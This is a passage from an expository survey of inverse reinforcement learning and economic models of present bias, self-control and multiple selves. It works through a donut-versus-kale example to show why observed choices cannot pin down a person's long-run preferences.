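Babeş-Vroman and colleagues tested the method on 12 walks through a grid with puddles. Five came from a walker who avoided puddles and seven from one who ignored them. The researchers allowed for five intentions, but the algorithm found only two distinct policies, and the other three were copies. When a walk was ambiguous, the algorithm split the probability between these two policies. In a second test, a person drove a simulated car in four styles, including one that was safe and one that hit every other car. The method learned more about the aim of a new drive than did a learner that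 pooled all the drives or one that ignored the earlier drives.

This method assigns one intention to a whole walk, so it would not work well for a person who sets out for a vegetarian café but goes into a donut shop halfway there.

### Switching partway through

In *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023), Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues let the intention change at any step. Their model adds a table of switching probabilities, such as a 5% chance that a person heading for kale will want a donut at the next step. Under each intention, the person chooses by the Boltzmann formula.

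The algorithm is again expectation-maximisation, but it estimates the probability that each individual step belongs to each reward function, and it uses the neighbouring steps as evidence too. If switches are rare, a single move towards the donut during a long walk towards the kale is more likely to be a slip than two changes of intention. The algorithm then re-estimates the switching probabilities and fits each reward function to the steps that probably belong to it.

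In the switching model, a person plans under each intention as if that intention will last forever. While the intention to eat kale is active, the person therefore has no reason to take a longer route to avoid the donut shop, or to pay someone to hide the donuts. Peysakhovich's walkers do take such precautions, because system 2 plans around the future penalty for overriding system 1. To explain a detour, the switching model needs noise, another intention or a reward for the longer route itself.

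Zhu and colleagues applied their model to mice that other researchers had recorded in a dark labyrinth with 127 locations. Ten of the mice were short of water, which was available at one location. A model with two intentions fit these mice best after a penalty for extra parameters. Zhu and colleagues called the intention that led the mice to the water "thirsty" and the one that led them back to the entrance "tired". The thirsty intention was more likely at first, and the tired one gradually replaced it.

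This model predicted the mice's moves better than an earlier method in which the weights on different goals drift smoothly. Zhu and colleagues conclude that mice change intentions in steps. In a simulated test, however, their method also did better when both methods were limited to one intention, so part of its advantage comes from a better way of solving the IRL problem, not from how it models changes in intention.

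*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (Ke, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses longer recordings of the thirsty mice and settles on three intentions: finding water, going home and exploring. In its model, the chance of switching intentions depends on where the mouse is, and rewards can depend on where it has just been. That history matters because the mice could get water only once every 90 seconds. When a mouse was exploring and already at the water port, the inferred reward was 1.0 for leaving and 0.4 for staying.

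*Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) replaces the table of switching probabilities with a small neural network that keeps a running summary of everything the mouse has done. On recordings held back from training, a single reward function gave the mouse's next move an average probability (geometric mean) of about 42%, while three intentions gave it about 52%. But the network's input at each step includes the move the mouse makes at that step. If the researchers used the same input for the test, the score partly measures how well the model explains a move it has already seen.

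The score kept rising as Sheng and colleagues added intentions, up to the six they tried. They reported three because further gains were smaller and three intentions were easy to interpret. With recordings of people steering a robot arm, they stopped at four because further intentions lasted too briefly to name. The number of reward functions in such a model therefore depends partly on how much detail the researcher wants.

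### Do the intentions conflict?

A single reward function could explain why a mouse seeks water and later goes home, if the description of its situation included how thirsty it was. The function could value water highly when the mouse was thirsty and rest when it was not. A switching model may predict behaviour better only because it makes up for something the observer did not record, so better predictions do not show that the rewards themselves switched. In Kim and colleagues' model of foresight, for example, the policy changes with circumstances while the reward stays the same.

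*Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hausladen, Engel and Schubert, 2026) applied Zhu and colleagues' method to people, using data from 2,938 participants in public goods games. In each round, players decide how much money to keep and how much to put into a shared pot, which the experimenter increases and divides equally among them. Contributing helps the group but costs the individual. After each round, players learn what the others gave on average.

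Hausladen and colleagues first grouped players whose contributions followed a similar pattern, even if the changes came in different rounds. They then fitted the switching model to each group. Adding a second intention improved the predictions most, and the two intentions corresponded to cooperating and keeping the money. Some groups cooperated throughout and others never did. The researchers classed 21.4% of participants as "Switchers", who moved back and forth between the intentions. In the 10-round games, these players had about a 50% chance of switching in each round.

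Hausladen and colleagues interpret the Switchers' behaviour as active experimentation, and advise partners to be patient with brief lapses in cooperation. But a player who chose at random in every round would also switch about half the time, and their choice in one round would not help predict the next. The Switchers' choices showed almost no connection between rounds either, so a single-reward model with a lot of noise could also describe them.

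Switchers were also less common in longer games. They made up 41% of participants in 7-round games, 34% in 10-round games, 10% in 20-round games and none in 30-round games. Hausladen and colleagues suggest that players explore both strategies at first and settle on one with experience. If so, many switchers were still working out how to play, and their switching would be weak evidence that they had two lasting sets of preferences.

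## The same choices read through rival models

Suppose an assistant has a record of 200 snack choices by one person. In 100 of them, the person chose a snack to eat at once and took a donut 80 times and kale 20 times. In the other 100, they ordered a snack for the next day and chose kale 80 times and a donut 20 times. These invented numbers resemble the reversals that Read and van Leeuwen found among employees in Amsterdam.

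Except where noted, the models below use the Boltzmann formula with α = 1. An 80 to 20 split gives log-odds of 1.39, as it did for the ten snack breaks earlier, so the log-odds of choosing the donut are +1.39 when the person eats at once and −1.39 when they order for tomorrow. Each model infers a preference from these two numbers.

### What each model infers

A learner that assumes one reward function, noise and no discounting must fit both halves of the record with the same difference in value between the snacks. The person chose 100 donuts and 100 kale smoothies in total, so the best estimate of that difference is zero. The learner infers that the person is indifferent between the snacks and predicts an even split in both situations. The record would be more than 10¹⁶ times as likely under a model that predicted 80 to 20 in favor of donuts in one situation and smoothies in the other.

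Adding a constant discount factor improves the fit, but the best-fitting factor is zero because a constant factor can't reverse the person's ranking of tomorrow's snacks. This leads to the odd conclusion that the person likes donuts better by 1.39 but places no value on tomorrow's snack, so they order it at random.

Present bias can explain both halves. Let P be the extra pleasure that a donut brings compared with kale, which comes at once, and let H be the extra harm, which comes a day later. With δ = 1, the two log-odds give

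P − βH = 1.39

β(P − H) = −1.39

In the second equation β multiplies both terms, because the pleasure and the harm of tomorrow's snack both lie in the future. Dividing by β gives P − H = −1.39/β. If β is 0.5, P is 5.55 and H is 8.32, so the donut is worth 2.77 less than the kale. If β is 0.8, P is 13.86 and H is 15.60, so the donut is worth 1.73 less. Every other β between 0 and 1 fits just as well, since there are two equations and three unknowns. In every case the kale is worth over 1.39 more than the donut. It makes no difference whether the person is naive or sophisticated, because neither choice involves predicting a later one.

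For Peysakhovich's model with two rewards, let B be system 2's value for the donut minus its value for the kale. Let A be the same difference for system 1, multiplied by the self-control parameter ψ. If system 2 does not discount (γ₂ = 1), the equations are

B + A = 1.39

B + γ₁A = −1.39

Subtracting one from the other gives A = 2.77/(1 − γ₁). If system 1 ignores the future, as the short-run selves do in Fudenberg and Levine's model, γ₁ is 0, A is 2.77 and B is −1.39. If γ₁ is 0.5, A is 5.55 and B is −4.16. The combined value of an immediate donut is +1.39 in both cases, as it must be to match the record.

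Both families can therefore produce almost any long-run preference for kale, from about 1.39 upwards. Present bias with β = 0.5 and two rewards with γ₁ = 1/3 give the same figure, −2.77. A designer who settles on one family but guesses its discounting parameter can be further from the truth than one who picks the wrong family.

### A person who makes no mistakes

The record also fits someone whose tastes vary from day to day and who never makes mistakes. Strack and Taubinsky (2026) prove in *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency* that an observer can seldom rule out this explanation from such data. With two snacks, the observer can rule it out only when the person's ranking on the day is always the reverse of the ranking they gave in advance.

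An example from Strack and Taubinsky can be adapted to the 200 choices. On 80% of days the person likes the donut better by 1 unit. On the other 20% they feel overfull and like the kale better by 5. Someone who doesn't know tomorrow's mood should order kale, because 0.2 × 5 is more than 0.8 × 1. Suppose the person can tell tomorrow's mood on a quarter of evenings. On those evenings they order donuts four times out of five, and on the rest they always order kale. That makes 20 donuts and 80 kale smoothies per 100 orders, which matches the record exactly with no noise in the choices.

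The sizes 1 and 5 are arbitrary, as β was in the present-bias model. The account works whenever the kale's advantage on the rare days is more than four times the donut's advantage on the common days. It requires the kale moods to be rare and strong, which a designer may find implausible for kale. Strack and Taubinsky themselves doubt that coincidence explains why, in most published experiments, people who revise their plans move towards immediate gratification.

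This kind of variation differs from the Boltzmann formula's noise, which has the same distribution whether the person is ordering or eating. Sadoff and colleagues rejected Boltzmann-type shocks in their grocery data, but their test does not rule out rare, strong moods.

### What an assistant should do

The assistant could serve the donut, remove it from the counter, offer a commitment the evening before, or ask. Its choice depends on how much better off the person would be if only kale were available. Under present bias with β = 0.5, the person would eat the donut at 80 of 100 snack breaks and kale at the other 20. Removing the donut would replace those 80 donuts with kale. Each donut is worth 2.77 less than kale, so the total gain would be 222.

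In the two-reward model, removing the donut also helps on those 20 occasions when the person picks kale. With γ₁ = 0, a person who picks kale beside a donut incurs a self-control cost of 2.77, which disappears when the donut is removed. Removal gains 80 × 1.39 = 111 from donuts not eaten and 20 × 2.77 = 55 from effort saved, for a total of 166, a third of which comes from occasions when the person's snack stays the same.

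| Model | Donut's value minus kale's | Gain from removing the donut at 100 breaks | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reward, noise, no discounting | 0 | 0 | Serve either |
| Present bias, β = 0.5 | −2.77 | 222 | Remove it or offer a commitment |
| Present bias, β = 0.8 | −1.73 | 139 | Remove it or offer a commitment |
| Two rewards, γ₁ = 0 | −1.39 for system 2 | 166, including 55 of effort saved | Remove it or offer a commitment |
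| Two rewards, γ₁ = 0.5 | −4.16 for system 2 | 444, including 111 of effort saved | Remove it or offer a commitment |
| Tastes that vary by day | +1 on most days, −5 on the rest | −80 | Keep both and ask on the day |

The gains for present bias and two rewards are calculated from the long-run view of the person's good, with the random part of each choice treated as a mistake. If the randomness reflects real shifts in appetite, removal also prevents the person from following them. Under the Boltzmann formula, the chance to follow them is worth 0.50 per break when the split is 80 to 20, so each of these gains falls by 50. All of them stay positive, because the smallest gain that present bias allows is 111.

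The advice changes if keeping donuts away inconveniences the person. Suppose the inconvenience is 2 units per break. Removal is still worthwhile if β is 0.5 or γ₁ is 0.5, where it gains 2.22 and 4.44 units per break before subtracting the inconvenience. It does more harm than good if β is 0.8 or γ₁ is 0, where it gains 1.39 and 1.66. The assistant's decision then depends much more on the discounting parameter, which the record doesn't determine, than on the number of selves.

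For the person with varying tastes, removing the donuts is a loss at any price. They eat a donut only on days when they like it better, so they lose 1 unit for each of the 80 donuts they miss. The assistant should let them choose at the counter, where they know their mood.

### Offering a commitment

An assistant that can't tell these people apart could offer each evening to have only kale at the counter the next day. The person with varying tastes would turn this down unless they knew that tomorrow was a kale day. The others should accept the offer if it is free, but they value it differently. These values, like the gains above, are calculated as if the random part of each choice were a mistake.

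A sophisticated present-biased person expects to eat the donut 80% of the time. The evening before, they value a donut 1.39 units less than kale, so they would give up 0.8 × 1.39 = 1.11 units to have the donut removed. A naive person expects to eat it only 20% of the time, as often as they order it, so they would give up only 0.28 units, even though removing it would help them just as much. Neither amount depends on β.

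With two rewards and γ₁ = 0, the price is 1.66, because system 2 also wants to avoid tomorrow's effort. With γ₁ = 0.5, removal saves 4.44, but system 1 already cares about tomorrow's donut and overriding system 1 this evening takes 2.77 units of effort, so the price is again 1.66. These figures assume Peysakhovich's naive system 1. With a sophisticated system 1, the compromise objective gives a price of 1.11, the same as for a sophisticated present-biased person.

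So the price a person will pay for commitment is better evidence of their foresight than of how strongly they prefer kale in the long run. Sadoff and colleagues found supporting evidence when they offered real shoppers the chance to commit to their advance grocery orders. About half accepted, but the more inconsistent shoppers were less likely to, which suggests that they were less aware of their inconsistency. An assistant that relies on voluntary commitment would tend to miss the people with the most to gain.

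Nor does the price show what the person is paying to avoid. Bénabou and Pycia, in *Dynamic Inconsistency and Self-Control*, take Gul and Pesendorfer's formula for the value of a menu and derive it from a struggle that the planner sometimes loses. In the earlier menu example, Gul and Pesendorfer's person always eats the kale but would give up 1 unit to avoid having to resist the donut. In Bénabou and Pycia's version the probability of giving in is

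[v(donut) − v(kale)] / [u(kale) − u(donut)] = (1 − 0) / (1 + 1) = 1/2

The second person eats the donut half the time, so the menu is worth the average of 1 and −1, which is 0. Like the first person, they would give up 1 unit to remove the donut, but only to avoid lapses. Removing it changes what the second person eats and how the first person feels.

### Asking

The assistant would learn little by asking "which do you want?", since the person would probably answer "kale" in the evening and "a donut" at the counter, and it already has both answers. It could learn more by asking how much money the person would give up, at a date well in the future, to get the snack they prefer.

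Strack and Taubinsky consider a person who says in advance that having the healthy snack is worth $1 to them. On the day, they would give up $1 for the unhealthy snack 80% of the time and $5 for the healthy one 20% of the time, so the healthy snack is worth only 20 cents on average. If moods alone explained the switch, the average would be $1, as it was in advance. This test works only if the person's mood doesn't affect how much they value the later money. It can't be done with choice frequencies, because a weak preference for the unhealthy snack on 80 days produces the same count as a strong one.

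### When the models agree

If the person had also ordered 80 donuts and 20 kale smoothies for tomorrow, there would be no conflict to explain, and every model above except the one with varying tastes would rank the donut first on these data alone. The two-reward learner would set A to 0 and B to 1.39, leaving system 1 with no influence on the choices. The varying-tastes model would still allow other readings, such as that the person nearly always knows tomorrow's mood and cares a great deal about the few days when they want kale.

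The models can also agree when the person is in conflict, if the designer serves the same long-run view in each. In the worked example, the present-bias and two-reward analyses both put kale first because both set aside the pull of the moment. Some economic models match even more closely. Fudenberg and Levine show that someone who receives unexpected cash at the nightclub will spend the same amount under their model as under beta-delta discounting if β = 1/(1 + γ), since the two objectives then differ only by a linear transformation. Gul and Pesendorfer report that in finite settings their model can produce any behaviour that beta-delta discounting can. In *Temptation and Taxation*, Krusell, Kuruşçu and Smith (2010) build a model of temptation that contains the beta-delta person as a special case, and use it to guide their judgement of that person's welfare.

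This kind of agreement is enough for some tasks. For example, an assistant that only has to decide which of two snacks to put at the front of the counter needs just the ranking, if the choice makes no one worse off.

### When they conflict

Models that fit the recorded choices equally well can predict different choices in a new situation. Suppose a bakery starts selling a donut that does half the harm, and the person orders a snack for tomorrow. With β = 0.5, the new donut's advantage is 0.5 × (5.55 − 4.16) = 0.69, so the learner predicts the person will order it 67% of the time. With β = 0.8, the advantage is 0.8 × (13.86 − 7.80) = 4.85, and the prediction is 99%.

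Longer delays separate the two families. If the person orders a snack for the day after tomorrow, beta-delta discounting with δ = 1 still predicts 80% kale, whatever β is, because β applies only once. The two-reward model with γ₁ = 0.5 discounts system 1's share a second time. The donut's combined value falls to −4.16 + 0.25 × 5.55 = −2.77, so the odds of choosing kale are 16 to 1, or 94%. With γ₁ = 0 the prediction stays at 80%, so this test works only if tomorrow's rewards carry some weight in system 1.

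Even the ranking is less secure than the worked example suggests, because the calculation allowed rewards only for eating. Suppose the person also gets pleasure worth 1.39 from ordering kale, perhaps because it feels virtuous. With β = 0.5, the record then fits P = H = 2.77, and the person has no long-run preference between the snacks.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, prove a general result of this kind for tasks that always end, where the learner may attach a reward to any step. Except in trivial environments, even unlimited observation of a person's choices leaves the reward too ambiguous to work out how that person would act with a different discount function, if the two functions weigh the next step differently. An assistant meant to serve a present-biased person's long-run interests faces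 this problem, because it must infer a reward from biased choices and then plan without the bias. The designer can narrow the possibilities by ruling out rewards for acts such as ordering, but must justify that restriction on grounds other than the observed choices.

The sharpest conflict arises within each model, in the same situation. With β = 0.5, the same P and H make the donut worse by 2.77 in the long-run view and better by 1.39 at the counter. With two rewards and γ₁ = 0, the donut is worse by 1.39 for system 2 but better by 1.39 in combined value. Under either model, a designer who chooses to serve the person as they are at the counter would give them the donut.

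## What choices can and cannot reveal

Several models fitted the 200 snack choices because each had some quantity that the choices did not determine, such as β or the strength of the person's moods. Several theorems show that neither a longer record nor a preference for the simplest explanation is enough to settle which model is right, but they also point to other kinds of observation that can tell particular models apart.

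### Any reward fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, begin by giving the learner perfect data. It already knows the person's whole policy π, so watching for longer would teach it nothing. The learner then has to split the policy into a reward function R and a planner p, which is their word for a behavioural model. The split fits if applying the planner to the reward produces the policy:

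p(R) = π

Any reward function can pass this test. The proof pairs it with a planner that ignores the reward and always produces π, which matches the person's observed behavior whatever the person wants.

Armstrong and Mindermann construct three "degenerate" pairs that fit any policy. Applied to a dieter who orders kale in the evening and takes a donut at the counter, they look like this:

| Planner | Reward function | What it implies |
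|---|---|---|
| Acts the same way whatever the reward | 0 for everything | The dieter wants nothing |
| Takes the action with the most immediate reward | 1 for ordering kale in the evening and 1 for taking a donut at the counter, 0 otherwise | The dieter never makes a mistake |
| Takes the action with the least immediate reward | −1 for those same two actions, 0 otherwise | The dieter always does the worst thing available |

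A more troubling pair of explanations comes from reversing a sensible one. Suppose the dieter is a naive present-biased planner who values kale more in the long run. If we multiply every reward by −1 and have the planner flip the sign of its rewards before planning as usual, the two reversals cancel and the predicted behaviour stays the same. But under the reversed explanation, the dieter values donuts more in the long run. An assistant might take away the donuts or cancel the kale, depending on which explanation it accepted.

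Multiple-self models have the same problem. If we reversed both rewards in Peysakhovich's model, along with the planner's response to them, system 2 would become the system that wants donuts, but every choice would stay the same.

The possible harm is large. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever an assistant does, there is some reward function under which it loses at least half as much as the worst possible policy could lose.

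### Why the simplest explanation need not be right

When several explanations fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object.

Suppose the shortest program for the dieter's policy is 10,000 bits long. For any pair that fits, running the planner on the reward generates the policy. This takes only a short extra instruction, so no such pair can be much shorter than 10,000 bits. The three degenerate pairs can each be built from the policy with another short instruction, so they are not much longer than 10,000 bits. The sensible pair can therefore be at most slightly shorter than the degenerate ones.

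Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the sensible pair is probably much longer. It would have to encode how strong each bias is in each situation, including why an irrelevant number seems to shift what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It would also have to encode someone's judgement of what is rational, which varies between cultures and even within one person. The claim about length is a conjecture, but the main conclusion does not depend on it, because a sensible pair as short as the degenerate ones would still not stand out from them.

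The reversed pair is about as long as the original, since it adds little more than two minus signs. A small difference could still matter to a learner that halves the prior probability for each extra bit. If the reversal takes 10 bits, the reversed pair gets about a thousandth of the original's weight. However, which of the two is shorter depends on the programming language, and the shorter one may have the wrong sign.

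This dependence on language also opens the theorem to an objection. Someone could invent a language in which the code for the sensible pair is "0". Armstrong and Mindermann reply that their result holds in any language with short programs for a few basic operations, such as reversing a sign or finding the largest number in a list. They acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable.

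They also consider other measures of simplicity:

- Counting running time as well as length does not help, because a planner that ignores the reward runs about as fast as the policy itself.
- Limiting only the reward's complexity favours the reward of zero, and limiting only the planner's complexity favours the planner that takes the most immediate reward.
- Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex excludes all three degenerate pairs. But a learner could still use one of them for evenings and another for the counter, which spreads the complexity between planner and reward.

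### What a normative assumption adds

Every day, people infer what others want, and they often reach the same conclusions. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond a preference for simple explanations and do not come from observation. These "normative assumptions", as they call them, are about which rewards are likely or what counts as roughly rational behaviour.

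A positive α in the Boltzmann formula, for example, means that people choose better options more often than worse ones. This excludes the planner that ignores rewards, the planner that seeks out the worst action, and the reversed pair. It still allows a reading in which the dieter never makes a mistake, because separate rewards for ordering kale and for taking a donut fit the dieter's choices. Ruling out rewards for placing orders, as suggested earlier, would exclude that reading.

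Every learner described so far relies on assumptions like these, so the theorem does not make preference learning impossible. Armstrong and Mindermann hope a few minimal assumptions would let a learner infer the rest from data.

Information about how a person reaches a decision could replace some of these assumptions. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat. Bob is betting very confidently, but Alice stays in. She may want Bob's money and believe the odds favor her, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and believe his confidence means he has the better hand. In this situation, the reward functions for these two motives are exact opposites.

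If Alice were a computer program, an observer could read the code. One version of the program would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and stay in if the estimate was above a half. The other would estimate it from Bob's behaviour and stay in if the estimate was below a half. With a human Alice, the observer would first need to know which brain activity represents her chance of winning, which is itself a problem of interpretation.

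### How many selves does a record need?

If a person's choices follow a single ranking of the options, whatever they pick from a large menu they must also pick from any smaller menu that still contains it. Economists call this condition the independence of irrelevant alternatives. The person who chose kale over frozen yogurt, but switched to yogurt when the menu also included a donut, violates this condition.

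In *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002) explain such choices with several rankings. The person's choice from each menu must be the best option according to at least one ranking. They consider an explanation more convincing when it needs fewer rankings.

With N options, N − 1 rankings are always enough to explain a person's choices. Let b be any option the person does not choose from the full menu. For every other option, make a ranking that puts that option first and b second. If the person picks something other than b from a menu, the ranking with that option at the top explains the choice. If they pick b, at least one other option must be missing from the menu, and b is the highest available option in the ranking that puts the missing option first.

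Two rankings can therefore explain any pattern of choices among three snacks. There are three menus of two snacks and one menu of three, which allows 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 possible patterns, and a single ranking can produce only 6 of them. If a model has two selves taking turns but doesn't specify when each one chooses, no pattern of choices among three snacks could be evidence against it.

The same model becomes easier to refute as the number of options, N, grows. Kalai and colleagues prove that the share of choice patterns that fewer than N − 1 rankings can explain tends to zero as N increases. With many options, two rankings fit almost none of the possible patterns, so fitting real data is a demanding test of a two-self model.

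*Rationalising Choice with Multi-self Models* (Ambrus and Rozen, 2015) studies models in which all the selves contribute to each choice. Even when the researcher knows how the selves' preferences combine, these models typically have no testable implications unless the researcher limits the number of selves. Additional selves can explain a surprising choice if their influences cancel out on other menus but change the outcome on the menu where the choice was made.

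The number of selves needed grows in proportion to the number of inconsistent choices. In the working-paper version of *Rationalizing Choice with Multi-Self Models*, Ambrus and Rozen (2008) add an assumption called scale-invariance and find that five selves are generally enough for each "mistake", so a person with three such inconsistencies would need at most 15. Peysakhovich's model can be refuted because it fixes the number of selves at two. The switching models of mouse behaviour are harder to refute when researchers keep adding intentions as long as the fit improves.

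The smallest number of rankings that fits a person's choices can differ from the number of motives the person has. Suppose a guest at a tea party always takes the second-largest slice of cake. Kalai and colleagues prove that explaining this habit takes three rankings with 8 slices and four with 16. But the guest may like cake and not want to look greedy. One ranking could express that preference if the description of each slice included how greedy taking it would look.

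An observer can also mistakenly infer a second self when a person has only learned something from the available options. In an example that Kalai and colleagues take from Luce and Raiffa, a diner chooses chicken over steak, but chooses steak when the menu also includes frog's legs. Two rankings fit this pattern, but one set of tastes could also produce it, because the diner may take frog's legs on the menu as a sign that the kitchen cooks steak well.

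### A gym membership with two meanings

Assuming that a person has only one reward function does not remove the ambiguity either. Skalse and Abate give an example in which a person either buys a gym membership, with a reward of −1, or goes home, with a reward of 0. After buying the membership, the person either exercises, with a reward of −16, or goes home. Exercising leads to a final step, enjoying the benefits, with a reward of 30.

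Under hyperbolic discounting with k = 1, a reward one step away counts for half its value and a reward two steps away counts for a third. At the start, buying and then exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so the plan looks attractive. After buying, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home looks better.

The person's behavior depends on how they handle this conflict. Skalse and Abate use "resolute" for a person who sticks to their original plan, which here means buying the membership and exercising. A naive person buys the membership but goes home. A sophisticated person goes home without buying it, because they foresee not using it.

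Suppose an observer watches a naive person who chooses by the Boltzmann formula with α = 1. The person buys the membership 73% of the time and, after buying, goes home 73% of the time. A different reward function predicts exactly the same behaviour. It assigns 1 to owning a membership, 0 to exercising, and −2 to the final step because the person feels stiff.

| | Skalse and Abate's reward function | Alternative |
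|---|---|---|
| Buying | −1 | 1 |
| Exercising | −16 | 0 |
| Final step | 30 | −2 |
| Buying, as a naive person values it at the start | 1 | 1 |
| Exercising, as the person values it after buying | −1 | −1 |
| Buying and exercising, with no discounting | 13 | −1 |

An assistant that took the long view should help the person to exercise in Skalse and Abate's version, but leave them alone in the alternative, where they enjoy having a membership more than using it. The two versions look the same to an observer because the final step involves no choice. The observer can infer only the value of exercise itself plus half the value of its after-effects, and many combinations give the same sum.

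Skalse and Abate characterise this ambiguity exactly. A learner with the right model of a naive or sophisticated person cannot separate two reward functions if, in each state, their Q-values differ by the same amount for every action. This is why a learner generally cannot work out which policy would be best for the same person if they did not have the bias. With k = 1, this result covers every exponential discount factor except 0.5, the weight the hyperbolic person gives to the next step.

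### Observations that separate models

More choices of the same kind would not resolve these ambiguities. Other kinds of observation can distinguish between particular models, but each kind requires its own assumption.

| Observation | Models it can separate | What the researcher must assume |
|---|---|---|
| A choice that the person reverses every time | Changing tastes from present bias or self-control costs | The person knows how often each mood occurs |
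| The price put on an option, in advance and on the day | Changing tastes from present bias or self-control costs | The person's mood does not affect the value of the payment |
| Responses to events that affect only the future | Exponential from beta-delta discounting | The events do not affect present enjoyment |
| Paying to remove an option | Consistent planning from sophisticated present bias or self-control costs | The person did not choose by mistake |
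| Preferring a smaller menu, then resisting temptation on the larger one | Sophisticated present bias from self-control costs | The person expected to resist |
| Predictions of one's own later choices | Naive from sophisticated present bias | The person reports honest predictions |

### Changed plans when tastes are uncertain

Strack and Taubinsky showed that when people choose between two snacks in advance and again on the day, changing moods can explain almost any pattern of reversals. Reversals alone therefore do not establish time inconsistency. In Read and van Leeuwen's experiment, about 49% of people chose a healthy snack in advance and 17% chose one on the day. Changing moods can produce roughly these averages. If 35% of people do not know what mood they will be in and the rest do, people who make no mistakes would choose the healthy snack 48% of the time in advance and 20% on the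 day.

The problem remains when people divide their time or money instead of choosing between two options. In another of Strack and Taubinsky's examples, a person plans to spend half of a budget in each of two periods. When the first period arrives, the person spends either 5/7 or 1/3 of the budget, with equal probability. On average, they spend slightly more than planned.

The present bias inferred from these choices depends on when the person learns about their needs. If the surprise concerns only the first period's needs, β is 2/3, which is a strong present bias. If it concerns only the second period's needs, β is 1.2, so the person gives extra weight to the future. If needs in the two periods move in opposite directions, β can be 1, which means the person is not inconsistent. These calculations assume logarithmic utility and equal average needs in each period, so even a researcher who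 knows that both hold cannot infer β from the choices.

Strack and Taubinsky prove that the choices of the person who planned an even split would rule out consistent planning only if that person revised the plan in the same direction every time. Ruling out inconsistent planning is at least as hard. If the person's ranking on the day differs even once from their ranking in advance, a time-inconsistent model can explain the data.

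Tastes appear to vary a lot in experiments. Sadoff and colleagues twice measured grocery shoppers' tendency to switch to less healthy food, and the correlation between the two measurements was only 0.2 to 0.33. Strack and Taubinsky calculate that stable differences between people therefore explain 4 to 11% of the variation. The rest comes from changing tastes, new information or other influences, so it is risky to treat each revision as a measure of someone's present bias.

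In a 2015 experiment by Augenblick and colleagues, participants divided unpleasant work between two dates. Strack and Taubinsky allowed for random changes in how unpleasant the work was at each date and found that the results were compatible with any average β from 0.66 to 1.12. They obtained this range even after discarding the most extreme 20% of individual estimates.

Prices are more informative, as the snack example showed. In a later experiment, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) asked people how much they would work at different wages, with the money arriving later. If β is 0.8, someone who agrees a week ahead to do an extra task for $4 will ask for $5 on average when the day comes, because the effort is now immediate but the payment is still in the future.

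The test again requires that mood doesn't affect the value of the payment, which Strack and Taubinsky find plausible for small sums that arrive much later. It also can't distinguish a person with one self from a person with two. In Fudenberg and Levine's model with γ = 0.25, resisting the temptation to avoid the work adds 25% to its burden on the day, and the same person again asks for $5.

### Inferring impatience from everyday decisions

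Outside experiments, researchers can rarely ask people to make the same choice twice, so they study a sequence of ordinary decisions. Abbring and colleagues prove that such a sequence alone gives no information about β or δ in their model of sophisticated planners. Once the researcher fixes the utility of one option in each situation, each pair of values for β and δ has exactly one set of utilities that fits the observed choice frequencies.

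In the gym example, if the alternative reward function assigns −1 instead of −2 to the final step, a person who does not discount will buy and skip the gym just as often as the present-biased person.

To make progress, the researcher needs an exclusion restriction, which is an assumption that some circumstance affects the person's future but not how much they enjoy today's options. Abbring and colleagues illustrate it with shoppers who become attached to the brand of margarine they last bought. The price of a rival brand does not change what the shopper gets from buying their usual brand today, but it may help predict future prices, and so how much the attachment will cost later. A shopper who looks ahead should consider this. In earlier work on these purchases, Daljord and colleagues estimated a discount factor of only 0.41 per week, assuming exponential discounting.

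Separating β from δ requires at least three periods. In the second-to-last period, only one period remains, and its weight is βδ. A period earlier, the person also considers a reward two periods away, with a weight of βδ². If β = 0.8 and δ = 0.5, the weights on rewards one and two periods away are 0.4 and 0.2. If β = 0.5 and δ = 0.8, they are 0.4 and 0.32. Only the person's treatment of the more distant reward can distinguish the two cases.

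In practice, this information is weak. Abbring and colleagues simulated the choices of a million people over three periods 100 times, with β = 0.8 and δ = 0.5. They recovered the product, 0.4, quite precisely, but their separate estimates of β and δ varied widely. They suggest that researchers should instead look for evidence closer to the defining features of present bias, such as reversals or a willingness to restrict one's own options.

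In *Identification of Time-Inconsistent Models*, Mahajan, Michel and Tarozzi (2025) combined data on households' purchases of insecticide-treated bed nets with survey answers. The households lived in areas of rural Odisha, India, where malaria is common, and the nets protect people only if they are re-treated regularly. The researchers asked households what they expected to happen, and assumed that these beliefs affected choices only through the value of the future. They also used answers about time preferences as imperfect clues to whether each household was consistent, naive or sophisticated.

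The estimated shares of households were about a third time-consistent, half naive and a sixth sophisticated. The estimated β was 0.06 for naive households and 0.16 for sophisticated ones. For the median household, present bias added malaria costs of about four times the price of a net.

A β of 0.06 reduces a future benefit of 100 to 6 before any ordinary discounting. Lack of cash or doubts about the nets could also make people neglect such a benefit. Neither seems a sufficient explanation here, since households could buy on credit and reported strong confidence in the nets. But the estimate depends on the rest of the model. When Mahajan and colleagues assumed that all types valued the same things within each period, the estimated present bias was even stronger.

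### When a person gets round to a task

Procrastination is only one possible explanation for when someone completes a task. Suppose a person must file a form today or tomorrow. Filing takes an effort of 1 on 30% of days and 5 on the rest, so the expected effort tomorrow is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 5 = 3.8. A person who doesn't discount the future files today if today's effort is less than 3.8. A present-biased person with β = 0.5 and δ = 1 files today if it is less than 1.9. Both file today if the effort is 1 and wait if it is 5, as would anyone with δ = 1 and β between about 0.26 and 1.

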